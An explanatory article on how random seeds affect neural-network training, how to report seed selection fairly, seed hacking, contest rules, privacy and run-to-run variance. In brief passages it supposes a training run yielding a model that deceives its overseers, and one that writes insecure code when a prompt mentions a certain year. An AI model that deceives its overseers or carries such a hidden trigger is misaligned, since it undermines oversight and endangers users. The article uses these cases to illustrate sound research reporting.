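# Choosing training seeds and initial conditions: fair reporting, variation between runs, and safety claims

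## What a training seed controls

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function does something useful. Several steps of training use random numbers, which software produces with a pseudorandom number generator. This algorithm turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but is always the same for a given seed. A different seed changes the initial weights or the order of the training examples, so training produces a different model. A developer can train several models with different seeds and keep the one with the desired property, so readers of a result about "the model" have reason to ask how many models the developer trained and how they chose that one.

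A *recipe* is everything the developer chooses about training except the sources of randomness: the data, the architecture (how the network's parts connect), the settings and the procedure. A *run* is one complete training of a model, so ten runs of the same recipe produce ten models.

### Where chance enters

Before training begins, the developer's software draws each of the model's weights at random, usually from a bell curve centred on zero whose width depends on how many connections feed the layer. These starting values are the model's *initialisation*. They are random because if all the weights in a layer started at the same value, its units would compute the same thing, receive the same corrections and stay identical.

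Training then proceeds in small steps. At each step the software takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a measure of how wrong the model's outputs are), and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. A random shuffle decides which examples share a batch and which come early. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists shuffling among the sources of chance and notes that some developers shuffle once, while others reshuffle before every pass through the data. It also lists data augmentation, which alters examples at random (flipping a picture left to right, say), and dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them.

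Reinforcement learning adds another source of random variation because the model produces its own training material. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A language model writes an attempt one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In one run, a lucky draw may solve a hard problem early, and training then reinforces whatever the model did. Another run of the same recipe may never find that solution.

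What a single seed controls depends on the software. In neural network libraries, the seed typically sets the initial weights and may also set the dropout choices and the make-up of the batches (Bethard, 2022, *We need to talk about random seeds*).

### Pretraining, post-training and sampling

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train the base model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse certain requests. Each stage has a seed, and the two seeds control different things.

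*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what its seeds control. The study uses base models with one billion weights from DataDecide, a public suite with three pretraining runs for each of 25 bodies of text. The pretraining seeds are 6198, 4 and 5, and each sets both the initialisation and the data order. Dropout is off. The post-training seed sets only the order of the examples, because the initial weights come from the base model. Runs that differ only in their post-training seed therefore start from the same trained network, whereas runs with different pretraining seeds start from unrelated networks.

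A *sampling seed* belongs to a finished model. It fixes the random draws the model makes when it writes an answer, so changing it changes the answer and leaves the weights alone. Chang and colleagues drew 20 answers per prompt from every model for this reason, since one answer is only one draw. (During reinforcement learning the distinction breaks down: the sampled attempts feed back into the weights, and the seed behind them is part of the training seed.)

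"We used ten seeds" can mean ten pretraining runs, ten post-trainings of one base model, or ten answers from one model. The weaker versions take less computing time, which pushes researchers towards them. Chang and colleagues reported that repeating one pretraining run took about 745 hours on an H200, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Post-training one model took about 30 hours, and collecting and judging all its answers took less than 2 hours.

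### Why the same seed can give a different model

Repeating a run with the same recipe and the same seed often produces a different model. Bethard counts using a single fixed seed among the risky habits of language-processing research, partly because it does not guarantee replication, and cites the software library TensorFlow, which has a history of giving different results from identical seeds, especially on GPUs.

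The trouble starts with addition. Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits and rounds off the rest. An example in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* needs only three numbers, 0.1, $10^{20}$ and $-10^{20}$:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the top line, the computer first adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$. The exact answer needs 22 significant digits, but standard arithmetic keeps about 16, so the 0.1 is lost in rounding. In the bottom line, the two large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains. The lab also added four numbers and their negatives, which should total zero, in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

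Training consists largely of long sums, which a GPU computes by dividing the terms among many cores. Different types of chip divide them differently, so the last digits of the results differ. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a language model built so that outsiders can recompute any step of its pretraining, therefore distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. Determinism means that a computation repeats exactly on the same machine in the same environment, while bitwise reproducibility means that the result is also the same, to the last bit, on different hardware. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but a run in that mode can still differ from an identical run on another GPU model.

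Even on one machine, the order of additions can vary between runs, because some GPU operations let each core add its share to a running total as soon as it finishes, and the cores' timing varies. Not all operations work this way. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU and got identical results every time. According to the lab, a language model normally uses no order-dependent operation of this kind when it computes an output. Training, however, commonly uses one in the backward pass of attention, where the software works out the corrections for the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. A version that avoids this variation exists, but it requires 40% more arithmetic. Summers and Dinneen could not seed the randomness in cuDNN, a library of GPU routines for neural networks, but they could switch it off, which reduced speed by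 about 15%.

A finished model can also give different answers to the same question, even at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token and no sampling seed matters. Companies process users' requests in batches, and the order of the sums depends on the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. This also affects reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own attempts. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte summarise an experiment by the same lab in which these numerical differences made training behave as if the attempts came from a slightly different model, and training became unstable unless the software corrected for them.

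### How small differences grow

Rounding errors in the last digit can matter because training does not always smooth them away. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) describe deep learning as sometimes extremely sensitive to such errors, and two sets of experiments illustrate this.

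Summers and Dinneen trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny images in ten classes. For each source of randomness, they trained 100 models, varying that source and holding the others fixed. Then they held every source fixed and changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, for instance from -0.0066514308 to -0.0066514313.

| What differed between the 100 runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test pictures on which two runs disagree |
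|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Data order | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Data augmentation | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| cuDNN's unseeded randomness | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The rows are nearly the same. Changing the tenth decimal place of one weight produced about as much variation between runs as redrawing all the weights, and combining the sources added almost nothing. In the one pair of runs followed closely, the accuracy gap was 0.18 points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but the two models finished at 90.0% and 90.12%. Typical pairs still disagreed on about one picture in ten at the end of training. The pattern held for a small language model and for ImageNet, a much larger picture collection. Purely linear models ended with identical predictions, but networks with just one hidden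 layer showed the pattern again.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked when in training this sensitivity arises. They trained a network up to some point, copied it, altered one copy slightly, and trained both to the end with identical data order and deterministic arithmetic. As a check they also trained pairs without any alteration, and those ended exactly identical, so any difference had to come from the alteration. To compare the finished networks they used the loss barrier. Take the weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ of the two networks, mix them in every proportion $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and find the largest amount by which the loss $\ell$ of the mixture exceeds the corresponding mixture of the two losses:

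$$\max_{\alpha}\;\big[\,\ell(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\,\big]$$

A barrier near zero means the two networks are close variants of one solution, and averaging their weights gives a network that also works. If the barrier is high, the two runs reached separate solutions and the averaged network performs badly.

Altering one weight in roughly a million at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier, even though the change was well below the noise that hardware introduces. The same change made after 0.5% of training had much less effect. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, had a visible effect. Despite the paper's title, the divergence did not grow exponentially as it does in textbook chaos. The group also considered whether the two networks might be the same network with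 its units in a different order. Reordering the units to match did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the networks differ in function, though a better matching method might still find an ordering that lowers them.

This result is in some tension with that of Summers and Dinneen, who introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes and still found nearly the full spread in accuracy. However, Kwok and colleagues made a single small change and then kept everything fixed, whereas Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue to the end of training. A network can be robust to one small perturbation and still drift under repeated ones. The two groups also used different measures, since Summers and Dinneen measured accuracy and Kwok and colleagues measured barriers.

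Post-training starts from a network that is well past the fragile stage, and Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks far more stable. However, the most heavily pretrained checkpoint was less stable under further training than earlier ones for the language model BERT on two of five tasks, and for the one-billion-parameter OLMo on mathematics problems. These results average only two runs each, but they make it unsafe to assume that a post-training seed is harmless.

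Most of these networks are tiny by current standards, but Chang and colleagues saw the same thing in one-billion-parameter pretraining. They started three runs from the same seed, code and initial weights. After a single step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights already differed by a few parts in a million. By step 100 the difference was about 2%. They also repeated one of DataDecide's runs for all 69,369 steps. The distance between the new and original weights was 1.34 times the length of the original weight vector. For two runs with different seeds, it was 1.42 times, close to the value expected for two unrelated vectors of equal length ($\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$). The repeat was therefore 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed, yet its loss on held-out text stayed within about 0.01 of the average for the released runs.

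A seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. For each released run that Chang and colleagues checked, one seed reproduced the initial weights exactly. The result of training also depends on the hardware and software, so a rerun with the same seed has to count as a new run.

### Three things to say about one model

Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same recipe, changing only the training seed, and gives each the same harmful requests. Nine models comply with some of the requests, and one refuses them all. The developer might make three different claims about this result.

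"This model refuses harmful requests" is a *claim about a model*. It concerns one set of weights, so the failures of the other nine do not make it false. They do affect how to check it, because the developer picked this model for its score on the same requests, and part of that score may be luck. The data used to pick a run are the *selection set*. To correct for the luck, the developer can measure the picked run once on separate data, called a *confirmation set*. Bethard quotes language-processing papers that choose the seed on validation data and report the result on test data, and he regards this as a safe use of seeds.

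"Models trained this way refuse harmful requests" is a *claim about a recipe*. All ten runs are evidence for or against it, and here nine count against it. The claim's scope depends on what the developer varied. If the ten models are ten post-trainings of one base model, they provide little evidence about a fresh pretraining run. Bethard makes a similar distinction between comparing the best model an architecture can yield and comparing the whole family of models it yields, and he wants the family to include variation in every setting. A recipe is narrower because its settings are fixed and only chance varies between runs.

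"Training this way can produce a model that refuses all these requests" is a *claim of possibility*. One run is enough to establish it if the measurement is sound, but the claim gives no information about how often such training has that result. Safety researchers often make claims of this kind about unwanted behavior. If one run in ten produced a model that had learned to deceive its overseers, that would show that such training can produce deception, whatever happened in the other nine.

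The claim that the model refused everything applies to one particular file of weights. If the developer lost that file and trained again from the same seed, the claim would not carry over to the new model. Chang and colleagues compared which jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a model's refusals) worked on an original model and on reruns of its training. A rerun from the same seed matched the original only slightly better than a run from another seed did.

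## Deciding whether a choice of seed is legitimate

A developer who has trained ten models has to keep one of them, and keeping the best is sensible. Whether the choice is legitimate depends on what the developer then claims. Four questions settle most cases, and they work best in this order:

1. Is the claim about a model, about a recipe, or only about what is possible?
2. On what data did the developer pick the seed?
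3. Did the developer measure the picked run on other data?
4. Does the published result come with the number of runs tried?

The claim comes first because it decides what the other answers are worth. Write the score of one run on the selection set as a sum:

$$y = \mu + m + e$$

Here $\mu$ is the average score of all the models the recipe would produce, $m$ is how much better or worse this model is than that average, and $e$ is the luck of the particular test items. A developer who keeps the highest $y$ of ten runs tends to get one with a high $m$ and a high $e$. New test items bring a new $e$, which is zero on average, so a confirmation set removes the gain from the original $e$ and leaves $\mu + m$, which is all that a claim about the model needs. Further testing of the chosen model can't reveal $\mu$ alone, so to support a claim about the recipe, the developer has to report all ten runs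 or train new ones.

The developer can use the confirmation set only once. If they dislike the result and try the runner-up on the same data, that data becomes a second selection set.

The confirmation score is a fair estimate for the picked model however many candidates the developer trained. The write-up should still state how many there were, because readers tend to take a published score as a sign of what the recipe usually gives, and anyone who retrains will draw a new $m$.

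### Four cases

Suppose a hospital post-trains a base model with eight seeds to sort incoming letters. It picks the model with the fewest errors on 2,000 old letters and tests that model once on 1,000 letters from a later month. It then installs the model and reports its accuracy on the later letters, stating that it was chosen as the best of eight. This choice of seed is legitimate because the hospital makes no claim about the other seven models or about one trained with a new seed.

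Suppose a researcher trains 20 models and finds one that writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain year. One of 20 noisy measurements may look alarming by luck, so she tries new prompts, and the behaviour persists. She then writes that this kind of training can produce such a model and did so in one run of 20. Her claim also passes the test, as a claim about what is possible. It would fail if she wrote that models trained this way write insecure code.

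Suppose a company trains 30 models with different seeds, picks the one with the highest score on a public benchmark, and publishes that score as the model's accuracy, with a note that it tried 30 seeds. The note is honest, but the score is still likely to overstate the model's accuracy, because picking the highest score favors models whose scores were raised by chance. The company could fix this by measuring the chosen model once on data that played no part in the choice and publishing that result instead.

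The last case is *seed hacking*, which means trying several seeds and reporting favourable ones as if they were typical. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) simulated this in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, using 500 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew ten classifiers at random, called the best three the "proposed method", and drew three more at random as the "baseline". Every win for the proposed method was false because both groups were trained with the same recipe.

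The proposed method came out better in 141 rounds under a paired t-test, a standard check on whether a difference could be chance. Bao and Bindschaedler would expect about 50 without any picking. A looser rule, which they describe as common, requires only that the higher average minus its standard deviation exceed the lower average plus its own. It gave a false win in 345 rounds. The accuracies of all 500 models lay between 98.17% and 98.33%. The trick works even when the seed matters this little, because both checks measure the gap between the averages relative to the spread of the results. Adding the words "top three of ten" to the team's paper would make the reporting honest, but the comparison would still be unsound.

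### Bethard's taxonomy

Bethard regards the seed as a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer fixes before training, like the learning rate (which controls how far each training step moves the weights). Developers search for good values of other hyperparameters, so he thinks they should search for a good seed too. He also sorted the uses of seeds in language-processing research into five kinds and counted them in 85 papers.

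| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best model | Safe | 12 |
| Building an ensemble | Safe | 13 |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | Safe | 12 |
| Using one fixed seed | Risky | 24 |
| Comparing methods by varying only the seed | Risky | 24 |

In his examples of picking the best model, the researchers disclose how they picked it. Björne and Salakoski (2018), who built a system for extracting biomedical events from text, wrote that they trained several models from random initialisations and kept the one that did best on validation data. Kuncoro and colleagues (2020) made clear that they picked the single seed that did best on the validation set and reported its results on separate test data.

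An ensemble combines the predictions of several models by vote. Changing the seed is an easy way to get models that make different mistakes. Bethard quotes one paper that combined five models trained with different seeds and another that combined eight. Nobody picks the best model, so there is no selection to correct for. A sensitivity analysis trains the same architecture with many seeds only to find out how much the seed matters.

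Bethard objects that a single fixed seed does not guarantee replication, because hardware and software can make reruns with the same seed differ. He also argues that an untuned seed understates a method's performance, as an untuned learning rate would. He cites Dodge and colleagues (2020), who tuned seeds and got simpler models to beat the published scores of more complicated ones on several tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Bethard accepts a single seed if a researcher can do only one run, provided that the paper warns that the result may underestimate performance.

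This advice assumes that the aim is the best score the architecture can reach. A single run poses a different problem for someone who wants to know what the recipe usually gives, because its score may be unusually high or low and nobody can tell which. Bao and Bindschaedler raise this problem. They re-tested 11 methods that claimed record results. All 11 reproduced in their original settings, but only seven fully delivered the claimed gains on other datasets or architectures. One of the faults they found in the others was reporting results from a single run.

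In June 2021 Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing papers, for articles containing both "random seed" and "neural network". The site returned at most 100 results, and 85 were relevant. He alone read them and assigned each to one category. He calls the count illustrative and thinks it understates the problem, because a paper that never mentions seeds probably used only one. He classified 48 of the 85 uses (56%) as risky, and in most years risky uses were about as common as safe ones. But half of those 48 are risky only if Bethard is right about comparing methods, and other researchers recommend the practice he warns against.

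### What scores over many seeds can compare

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), quoted by Bethard, re-ran two implementations many times, changing only the seed, and reported a statistically significant difference between the two sets of scores. Crane (2018) urged researchers to publish the distribution of results over a range of seeds instead of single values, because that allows a fairer comparison.

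Bethard agrees that distributions are better than single numbers, but he objects to varying only the seed. For comparing the best model each architecture can yield, as on a leaderboard, most seeds produce models that nobody would submit. For comparing the full range of models each architecture can yield, the seeds give a small, biased sample because the learning rate and all other settings stay fixed. He makes an exception for the rare case in which a user can vary only the seed.

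Whether this objection holds depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose recipes A and B both have fixed settings, and the reader wants to know which will do better the next time someone trains them. Comparing runs that differ only by seed tests this directly, because the next run will also differ only by chance. For claims about a recipe, like this one, Reimers, Gurevych and Crane have the stronger argument.

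If the reader instead wants to know whether architecture A is better than architecture B, the choice of settings matters too. A may be ahead only because its inventors tuned its learning rate and left B's at the default, and running more seeds would not remove that advantage. Bethard is right about this larger claim, which is the one papers usually make when they say "our architecture is better."

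His own remedy for leaderboards is to tune every setting, including the seed, take the best model from each side, and compare the two with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws test items at random with replacement and scores both models on each draw. This measures the uncertainty in $e$, but not how much the result depends on luck in the search. Another laboratory trying another ten seeds would find two other winners, perhaps in the opposite order. The bootstrap therefore compares two particular sets of weights, and learning more about the architectures would require repeating the whole search. The two sides also need equal effort. A laboratory that tries 100 seeds for its own architecture and five for its rival's has an unfair advantage that the bootstrap cannot detect, which is one more reason to publish the number of runs.

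### How contests draw the line

Organisers of training contests have to turn these distinctions into rules, because entrants have an incentive to look for a lucky run. In Parameter Golf, which OpenAI ran from 18 March to 30 April 2026, entrants trained a small language model to predict held-out text as well as possible. The weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight H100 GPUs.

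The contest's guidance allowed entrants to tune the settings of Adam, a widely used training algorithm, over a series of runs. Entrants could be disqualified for brute-forcing seeds, such as by trying thousands and submitting the best one without disclosing the search. A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (the unit of the prediction loss), with enough logs from separate runs to show the gain at $p < 0.01$. If the true gain were less than 0.005 nats, results this good would occur less than 1% of the time.

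The guidance objects to brute-forced seeds as a way of sneaking in extra computing beyond the ten minutes. This reason is weak on its own, because a hundred runs spent on Adam's settings also use extra computing, and the organisers admitted that they had no perfectly clean line. The legal terms, which cover eligibility and licensing (OpenAI, 2026), do not mention seeds, but they let the company disqualify anyone it believes has tried to impair the fairness of the challenge.

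The significance test gives some protection that a ban on seeds cannot, but its $p$-value is correct only if the logs are a fair sample of the entrant's runs. An entrant who trains 20 and submits the best five violates this condition, in the way that Bao and Bindschaedler simulated. Even when entrants are honest, some entries can pass by luck if there are enough of them. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports over 2,000 submissions from more than 1,000 people. If 2,000 entries were all exactly at the threshold, about 20 would reach $p < 0.01$ by chance. OpenAI says that it independently reproduced every submission on the record leaderboard, which is a better safeguard because the organiser does the new runs.

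Parameter Golf resembles an older contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, which Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, describe. Entrants race to train a language model on eight H100s until its loss on a fixed validation set is 3.28 or lower. The record fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two and a half in October 2025. The three listed rules contain nothing about seeds. They require that the *mean* loss be at or below 3.28, again with enough runs for $p < 0.01$. One standard way to check this is a one-sided t-test on $n$ runs with average loss $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$:

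$$t = \frac{3.28 - \bar{x}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

With five runs, $t$ has to exceed about 3.75. If the runs had a standard deviation of 0.001, their average would have to be 3.2783 or lower. With 20 runs and the same standard deviation, $t$ only has to exceed about 2.54, and an average of 3.2794 would be low enough. An entrant whose recipe barely reaches the target therefore has to train many times to prove it and can't rely on one lucky run.

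Both contests waive the test for entries that only make the code faster and don't change the learning. Entrants should still have to show that their changes don't affect learning, because the speedrun accepted records under this waiver that missed the target. An entrant's statistical testing later showed that records 23 and 24, and very probably 22 and 25, averaged 3.281. Jordan, who maintains the contest, said the probable cause was his own change to some number-conversion constants when he re-timed record 21. He let the records stand. The miss is tiny, but successive records sometimes differ by less than half a second, so a slightly laxer target can decide who holds the record.

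MLPerf, an industry benchmark, scores hardware and software systems by how long they take to train a model to a fixed quality. A lucky seed can shorten that time because the model reaches the target in fewer passes through the data. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) shows that the number of passes varied substantially between runs that differed only in their seed. For MiniGo, a program that learns to play Go, the number varied considerably even between runs with the same seed.

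According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the organisers score each entry by dropping the fastest and slowest runs and averaging the rest. They put the remaining uncertainty at very roughly 2.5% either way for imaging tasks and 5% for others, so a lead of 2% between two vendors means little. Except in the separate suite for scientific supercomputing, they have also corrected results that reached the target in fewer passes than the reference version did with the same hyperparameters, scaling the time up to match the expected number of passes. If the reference needs 40 passes and an entrant's runs need 36, the entrant gets the time for 40. Entrants therefore gain nothing by searching for fast seeds, and nobody has to prove that they did so.

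The minimum number of runs MLPerf requires varies widely by task. A table in Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* lists 40 for segmenting medical images, 10 for speech recognition, five for image classification and three for a large language model. The minimum for the language model is presumably low because training one is expensive. If the organisers drop the fastest and slowest of the three runs, only one is left.

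MLPerf also requires entrants in its main division to use hyperparameters equivalent to the reference, so they cannot freely tune even the learning rate. This makes sense because MLPerf ranks machines, and a better learning rate does not make a machine better. Parameter Golf and the speedrun rank recipes, which include the learning rate, but the seed is not part of either a machine or a recipe.

A check also has to cover the number that decides the ranking. The Hugging Face user vineeth98 runs a speedrun for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights. Entrants have to train a model with 1.5 billion weights to score 57% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and every record gets three re-runs with fresh seeds before it counts. One reply to the announcement pointed out that the re-runs show that the 57% is not a fluke, but the leaderboard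 ranks entries by time. If the record is the fastest of the three times, luck still affects the ranking.

### Why a learning rate is different

Bethard would tune the seed like any other setting, although he grants that there is no intuitive explanation of why one seed should be better than another. That concession matters more than he allows. Write $\lambda$ for the learning rate, and the score of a run becomes

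$$y = \mu(\lambda) + m + e$$

A better learning rate raises $\mu$, the average over all future runs, whereas a different seed draws another $m$ without changing $\mu$. Other people can therefore use the result of a learning-rate search, but the result of a seed search applies only to one model.

The contests provide some evidence for this. Many Parameter Golf submissions were small changes to existing top entries, and OpenAI observed that strong ideas spread quickly and others refined them. Jordan and colleagues scaled up the speedrun's October 2024 recipe to 1.5 billion weights and matched the original GPT-2 of that size on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, for $233 of computing against $576 for the baseline. The recipe's gains therefore carried over to a different model size and a different test. A seed's benefit could not have carried over, since the larger network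 has different weights to initialise. On most hardware, rerunning a lucky seed may not even reproduce its result, because rounding differences alone can lead to a different model.

In a learning-rate search, results at 0.001 and 0.01 also help predict the result at 0.003, whereas in a seed search, results for seeds 41 and 43 don't help predict the result for seed 42. Chen and Wen (2022), writing on reproducible training, noted that there were no techniques for tuning seeds during a hyperparameter search, and Bethard describes the usual strategy as trying several random seeds.

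Tuning a learning rate also involves luck. A researcher who tries 50 learning rates with one run each has also made 50 draws of $m$ and $e$, and the winning learning rate probably won partly because of favorable draws of both. The researcher can correct for this by choosing a learning rate, training several new runs with seeds not used in the search, and reporting all of them. Evaluating these runs on a separate test set gives a fair estimate of $\mu(\lambda)$ for the chosen learning rate.

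None of this is a reason to avoid picking a seed for a model that people will use. The hospital with the eight runs wants its letters sorted well, so $m$ is worth having even if nobody can reproduce it.

### When the guarantee depends on chance

Bao and Bindschaedler acknowledge the hospital's reasoning that the model in use arguably matters more than the models someone could have trained, but they describe a kind of training for which this reasoning fails.

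Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a model can reveal about any one record in its training data. A training procedure $F$ satisfies it, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for any two datasets $D_0$ and $D_1$ that differ by one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[F(D_0) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[F(D_1) \in S] + \delta$$

With small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, the procedure is almost equally likely to produce a given model whether or not a particular person's record was in the data, so nobody can infer much about that person from the model. The probabilities refer to the random draws inside $F$. In the usual method, DP-SGD, the software computes the correction that each training example would make to the weights, shortens any correction above a set length, adds them up, then adds random noise drawn from a bell curve. The noise hides any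 single example's contribution. A pseudorandom generator produces this noise from a seed.

Now suppose the developer publishes the seed. Anyone can regenerate the noise, and $F$ has only one possible result for each dataset. Let $S$ contain only the model that $D_0$ produces. The left side of the inequality is then 1. If $D_1$ produces any other model, the right side is just $\delta$, which is tiny, so the inequality fails however large $\varepsilon$ is. An attacker who wants to know whether a certain patient was in the data can train with and without that patient and see which result matches the released model. Rounding differences between machines might prevent an exact match, but they don't guarantee privacy.

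Picking the best run causes the same problem less directly. If a developer trains with seeds 1 to 10 and releases the most accurate model, an attacker who knows this rule can repeat the process to find the seed. Disclosing the rule helps in every other case, but here it makes the attack easier. Bao and Bindschaedler conclude that selecting the seed on any criterion an adversary knows or can replicate breaks the guarantee, and that the seed must be truly random.

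Keeping the ten seeds random and secret is safer, but the privacy figure calculated for one run still does not cover the released model. The definition applies to everything that leads to the release, so $F$ now includes all ten training runs and the comparison between them. One person's record might decide which run is released, so a valid calculation has to account for the nine discarded runs and the selection itself.

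Picking a favorable seed is also more tempting here, because the added noise tends to spread the results. When Bao and Bindschaedler trained 500 classifiers from scratch without differential privacy, the best and worst were 3.61 percentage points apart. At $\varepsilon = 4$, the gap was 5.57 points.

The privacy guarantee depends on the noise and the random choice of examples for each batch, not on keeping the initial weights secret. If the software seeds the initial weights separately from the noise and batch selection, a developer can fix the initial weights in advance and publish them, as long as nobody used the private data to choose them.

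## Measuring how much results vary between runs

The score formula in the last section had a single term for the difference between one run and its recipe's average. That difference has several causes, and some take far more compute to vary than others. A new pretraining run can take a month of GPU time, while generating a new answer takes a few seconds. To measure run-to-run variance, a researcher decides which causes to vary, estimates how much each contributes, and uses the remaining compute where it reduces the uncertainty most.

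### Choosing what to vary

Repeated runs measure only the variation caused by what the researcher lets change between them. *WinDOM* (2026), a study of small models that learn to find buttons and fields on a screen, repeated its best reinforcement-learning run with three seeds. The seed determined the choice of 8,000 training prompts, their order and the random draws in the model's attempts, but all three runs started from the same checkpoint. Their scores differed by at most 0.9 percentage points on each of three tests. Because the earlier stages weren't repeated, these results don't show how much variation those stages might add.

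The runs should also vary as much as they would in practice. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) took an agent with 35 billion weights that operates web pages from screenshots and trained it to make corrections, such as clicking a filter it tended to overlook. They measured how often it made the correction on test screens that called for it. When they built different training sets by subsampling one batch of recorded attempts, the standard deviation of this rate between runs was 0.18, and none of 24 runs failed badly. With freshly collected batches, the standard deviation was 0.36, and 3 of 10 runs made the correction less than 10% of the time.

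Initialisation and data order are usually best treated as a single source of variation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models on artificial statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new geometry task. Accuracy on combinations of cities that the fine-tuning had not covered ranged from 7% to 50%, although the final pretraining losses all lay within a 5% band. To find the cause, they combined the initial weights from each of ten runs with the other runs' data orders. A run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights did with other data orders nor how its data order did with other initial weights. Searching for a good initialisation on its own would therefore not have helped, at least in this toy setting.

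### Nesting the runs

Because post-training starts from a base model and answers come from a post-trained model, the natural design is nested. The researcher pretrains $a$ base models, post-trains each of them $b$ times, and has every resulting model take the whole test $m$ times with different sampling seeds. (In this section $m$ is a count, not the luck of one model.) Let $P$ be the variance that pretraining adds to the score, $F$ the variance that post-training adds, and $S$ the variance between one model's repeated tests. The average of all the scores estimates the recipe's mean, and the variance of that estimate is

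$$\frac{P}{a} + \frac{F}{ab} + \frac{S}{abm}$$

Each variance shrinks with the number of independent draws at its own level, and only $a$ appears under $P$. Suppose the three standard deviations are 3, 2 and 1 points, so that $P = 9$, $F = 4$ and $S = 1$, and each model takes the test once. Six post-trainings of one base model give

$$\sqrt{9 + \tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 3.1 \text{ points of error,}$$

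while two post-trainings of each of three base models give

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{9}{3} + \tfrac{4}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}} \approx 2.0 \text{ points.}$$

Both designs produce six models. With a single base model the error can never fall below 3 points, however many post-trainings the researcher adds.

Worse, the researcher with one base model will not notice how large her error is. Her six scores differ only because of post-training and sampling, so their standard deviation will be about $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ points. Dividing by $\sqrt{6}$ gives an apparent error of 0.9 points, less than a third of the real one.

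The variances can be estimated by subtraction, starting at the bottom. Take three base models with two post-trainings each, and suppose the scores are 70 and 73, 76 and 75, and 71 and 69. Within the pairs the variances are 4.5, 0.5 and 2, or 2.33 on average. Two post-trainings of one base model differ both in training and in sampled answers, so 2.33 estimates $F + S/m$. (Having each model take the test several times gives $S$ directly, and subtracting $S/m$ leaves $F$.) The three pair averages are 71.5, 75.5 and 70, with a variance of 8.08. This figure still contains half of the 2.33, because each average covers two models. Hence

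$$P \approx 8.08 - \frac{2.33}{2} = 6.92,$$

a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The subtraction sometimes gives a negative number when $P$ is small, and researchers then usually report zero.

*GSLM2* (2026) applies this method to a speech language model built on a separately pretrained audio encoder. The encoder's pretraining accounted for 67% to 98% of the variance, depending on the test. This estimate assumes that the two stages contribute independently, and that the leftover variance measured on one layer of one encoder holds for all the others. Chang and colleagues applied the full nested design to jailbreaks. They attributed 49% of the variance in how often a model is jailbroken to its data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed.

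The base models also have to be a fair sample. Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their 278 pretrained models with 14 seeds each and found that the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. But the seven included at least one of the three best models, which would happen only about 7% of the time if they were picked at random. A sample that deliberately spans the best and the worst models exaggerates $P$. The experiment also casts doubt on the assumption of a single $F$, because the fine-tuning seed had a large effect only on models near the boundary between success and failure.

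### Where to spend the compute

Once there are rough figures for the variances, the best design follows from the prices. If a pretraining run costs $c_P$, a post-training run $c_F$ and one pass through the test $c_S$, the smallest error for a given budget comes at about

$$b = \sqrt{\frac{F}{P}\cdot\frac{c_P}{c_F}}, \qquad m = \sqrt{\frac{S}{F}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_S}}$$

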